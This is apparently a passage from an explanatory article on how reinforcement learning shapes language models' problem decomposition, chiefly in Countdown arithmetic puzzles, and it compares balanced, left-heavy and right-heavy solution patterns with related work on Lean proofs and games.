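```

The top of each tree is the last operation in the calculation, and each branch below it is a subtask. The first tree is *balanced*, with two numbers on each side. The second is *right-heavy*, with one number on the left and three on the right. The earlier answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is *left-heavy*.

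Replacing the numbers with letters gives a *pattern*, such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). In addition and multiplication, where order doesn't matter, the larger part goes first, so 4 × (30 − 25 + 3) also counts as left-heavy. Only answers whose last operation is subtraction or division can be right-heavy. There are 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four, 558 for five and 3,494 for six.

Park and colleagues use the patterns to separate two abilities that other studies often mix. *Length generalization* means solving larger puzzles than those in training. *Compositional generalization* means using a pattern absent from training in a puzzle of a familiar size. Yuan and colleagues tested their model on chains of string functions that were both longer and newly combined, so success could reflect either ability.

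Standard Countdown data is a poor basis for this comparison because it consists mostly of additions and subtractions. In 10,000 puzzles from one widely used collection, 18 of the 114 patterns for three and four numbers did not appear. Park and colleagues instead chose a pattern first, then filled in numbers, aiming for 4,000 puzzles per pattern. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers.

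### Larger puzzles and missing patterns

The table gives pass@32 before and after training.

| Numbers in the puzzle | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | 42% → 100% | 66% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| 4 (in training) | 0% → 93% | 20% → 94% | 36% → 98% |
| 5 (new) | 2% → 68% | 3% → 68% | 8% → 75% |
| 6 (new) | 1% → 41% | 0% → 45% | 2% → 45% |

The averages leave out unstable runs, and the 7B figures come from just before that model's training reward began to fall. Single attempts succeeded less often, 36–46% of the time with five numbers and 10–18% with six. The models could also use more tokens on larger puzzles, so some of the success may come from longer searches. But the base models, which seemed to be guessing, solved almost none of these puzzles.

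To test compositional generalization, the researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and 14 related four-number patterns from the training data. Before and after training, they sampled 1,024 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each test puzzle. Each pattern had ten test puzzles, so the counts below are out of 10,240 responses.

| Withheld pattern | Correct uses on its own puzzles, before | After |
|---|---|---|
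| A ÷ B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A ÷ B + C ÷ D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A ÷ (B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| (A ÷ B + C) ÷ D | 0 | 21 |

The model may have received some training signal on the withheld patterns, although Park and colleagues say it received none. For example, a program could generate the puzzle "make 7 from 2, 4 and 5" from the permitted answer 4 + 5 − 2. The answer 4 ÷ 2 + 5 uses a withheld pattern, but it is also correct and would earn the full reward. The paper doesn't mention removing such puzzles. They should be uncommon with numbers up to 99, but a training set of hundreds of thousands of puzzles could still contain some.

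Removing a random half of the patterns also did little harm. The trained models still produced more than 95% of all the patterns and answered nearly 70% of four-number attempts correctly. But removing every right-heavy pattern made all three training runs fail, and the model learned only to collect the small reward for correct formatting. Training only on three-number puzzles had the same result. Three runs per condition is a small test, but here easy problems alone were not enough, just as hard problems alone were not enough in the chain experiments.

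### Balanced splits first

During training, the models became reliable at balanced patterns first, then left-heavy ones, then right-heavy ones. The same order appeared on five-number puzzles, in Qwen3-1.7B, and in Llama-3.2-3B after a little fine-tuning on the format.

The next table shows *precision* on four-number puzzles at the end of training, or at the best checkpoint for the 7B model. Precision is the share of a pattern's uses that gave a correct answer.

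| Last operation | Shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction | Left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction | Right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |
| Division | Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division | Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division | Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Balanced trees are shallower, which may be why they are easier. Left-heavy and right-heavy trees are equally deep, so depth can't explain the difference between them. Park and colleagues call their explanation the *lookahead bottleneck*. A model that writes the right-heavy expression 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) from left to right commits to dividing 8 before it has worked out the divisor. With the left-heavy (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, it has already written the expression in parentheses when it reaches the multiplication.

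They tested this by training the 3B model to write answers in *prefix notation*, which puts each operation before both of its parts. The right-heavy answer becomes div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). The model must now also choose the operation in a left-heavy answer before writing the complicated part. As the account predicts, the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns mostly disappeared, while balanced patterns remained easiest.

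The table gives only limited support for a lasting bottleneck, though. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy patterns was large only in the smallest model. It was 1 or 2 points in the 3B model, and the 7B model was slightly better at right-heavy subtractions than left-heavy ones. Some of the right-heavy averages also varied by more than 10 points between runs.

Supervised fine-tuning produced a different order. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to reproduce correct answers without any working, and it learned right-heavy four-number patterns first and balanced ones last. This ranking comes from one run and uses a precision threshold of 50% instead of the usual 80%, because few patterns became reliable. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning, rather than the task, produces the usual order.

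That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their description of right-heavy structures as a "fundamental bottleneck for autoregressive models", meaning models that write one token after another. The fine-tuned model also writes this way, and it can't work anything out before it answers. A better explanation may be that right-heavy answers are hard to find. Fine-tuning gives the model those answers, while GRPO can't reinforce one until the model has produced it.

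A model that reasons before answering can also avoid choosing a first step without knowing where it leads. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) illustrates this lookahead problem with a graph in which several paths leave a central point but only one reaches the goal. Choosing the first step requires looking ahead, but a solver can trace the path backward from the goal and then reverse it. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses similar graphs to study planning without written steps. It avoids reinforcement learning because that training usually lets a model write down its intermediate steps.

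In Countdown, a model could write, "24 is 8 ÷ 1/3, so I need to make 1/3 from 3, 3 and 8." Once it had found the bracketed expression, it could write the final answer in any order. Stated subgoals should therefore help most on right-heavy puzzles, and less on the small puzzles where primed Llama gradually stopped using them. Park and colleagues didn't count subgoals in the traces. Finding more of them in successful traces for right-heavy puzzles than in those for left-heavy puzzles would suggest that the models use subgoals to get around the lookahead problem.

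### Whether knowing when is knowing how

The base model could already write all 15 withheld patterns. The published counts add up to 28,733 uses in its answers, but only 513 of those correctly solved a puzzle made from the same pattern. After training, 30,934 of 88,698 uses did, so the share rose from about 2% to 35%. Park and colleagues conclude that before training, the model had little or no ability to tell when these patterns applied.

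This resembles the earlier finding that reinforcement learning teaches models when to reason, but in Countdown the main difficulty is choosing the right pattern. Almost any language model can write 4 ÷ 2 + 5. It is harder to see that 7 splits into 2 and 5, and that 4 and 2 can make the 2. A base model that writes this expression as one of many guesses has not usefully decomposed the problem. Learning when to use a decomposition therefore counts here as learning to decompose. It fits composition better than amplification, at least for the patterns that the base model never used correctly on the puzzles they solve.

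But a tree can't show whether the model chose the pattern in advance or tried expressions until one worked and reported that one. If it relied on trial and error, training would have improved search and verification more than the choice of subtasks. Counting the attempts before each correct expression would help distinguish these explanations.

Later work suggests that a model's choice of how to begin is also where training narrows the range of solutions it finds. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and grouped Countdown solutions by their first number and operation. Between training steps 50 and 275, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of a puzzle's distinct solutions found in 320 responses fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

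They then gave the trained model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", chosen because at least one solution begins that way. The rate of correct solutions starting with the chosen number and operation rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same kind of help, the model from step 50 had reached only 11.3%. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. The opening helps by ruling out false starts, but Zhou and Li estimate that random continuations from it would succeed only about 7% of the time.

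They illustrate this narrowing with a word problem. Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year, but he baked 15 more than he intended, dropped 5, and has 110 left. The question is how many he baked last year. Qwen2.5-7B worked backward from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The version that Zeng and colleagues had trained never did so in 64 attempts and nearly always set up an equation instead. Both methods decompose the problem correctly, so losing one did no harm here, but it could on a problem better suited to working backward.

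In Park and colleagues' experiments, pass@32 rose at every puzzle size, so such training doesn't always reduce the number of solvable puzzles. Their balanced data may have helped. When they trained the 3B model on a standard collection, at least a tenth of the four-number patterns never appeared in its output. They also found that PPO left more patterns unused than GRPO did.

### Lookahead in proofs and games

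Park and colleagues looked for the same preference in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When the goal is to prove that one statement holds if and only if another does, a step called `constructor` splits it into two parts, one for each direction. They counted the steps in each part and called a proof left-heavy if the first part contained at least 60% of the steps, right-heavy if at most 40%, and balanced otherwise.

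They compared proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a prover trained with reinforcement learning, with the data from its earlier supervised fine-tuning.

| Proofs | Balanced | Left-heavy | Right-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the fine-tuning data | 51% | 14% | 35% |
| By the trained prover, on 100 problems from that data | 56% | 16% | 29% |
| By the trained prover, on other problems | 68% | 19% | 13% |

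The reference proofs for the other problems were spread almost evenly across the three shapes, so the prover strongly favoured balanced proofs on those problems. But the developers had not released the model from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this comparison which stage of training caused the shift. Fine-tuning could have caused it, since a fine-tuned model doesn't necessarily reproduce the proportions in its data.

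The lookahead account also fits these proofs less well than the researchers suggest. In Lean, `constructor` comes before both parts of the proof, as an operation does in prefix notation, so choosing it should require the same lookahead whether the longer part comes first or second. In Countdown, prefix notation removed most of the difference. The shortage of right-heavy proofs may therefore have another cause.

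A prover with versions from before and after reinforcement learning would allow a cleaner test. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) uses DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 because that prover has both. The paper fixes the first step of a proof and lets the model write the rest, to examine whether reinforcement learning has left useful openings unexplored. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) has a language model reconstruct the idea behind each solved proof, so that the prover can learn from explicit plans instead of relying on plans to emerge from rewards.

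Reinforcement learning can improve lookahead when the model writes it out. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), an agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the agent to predict the results of its plans. Before reinforcement learning, only 32% of the agent's second plans followed a first plan that had failed. Afterwards, all of them did. The agent had learned to look for another plan only when it needed one, so reinforcement learning again improved its judgment of when to use an existing skill.

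Good moves don't necessarily come from looking ahead, however. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe. In positions with at least five legal moves, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose a best move 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random play. Its internal states clearly separated boards by the stage of the game, but only weakly by whether the player had to block or could force a win. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Some inconsistency is harmless because several moves can be equally good, but a player that worked out the consequences of each move would have little reason to treat a rotated board differently.
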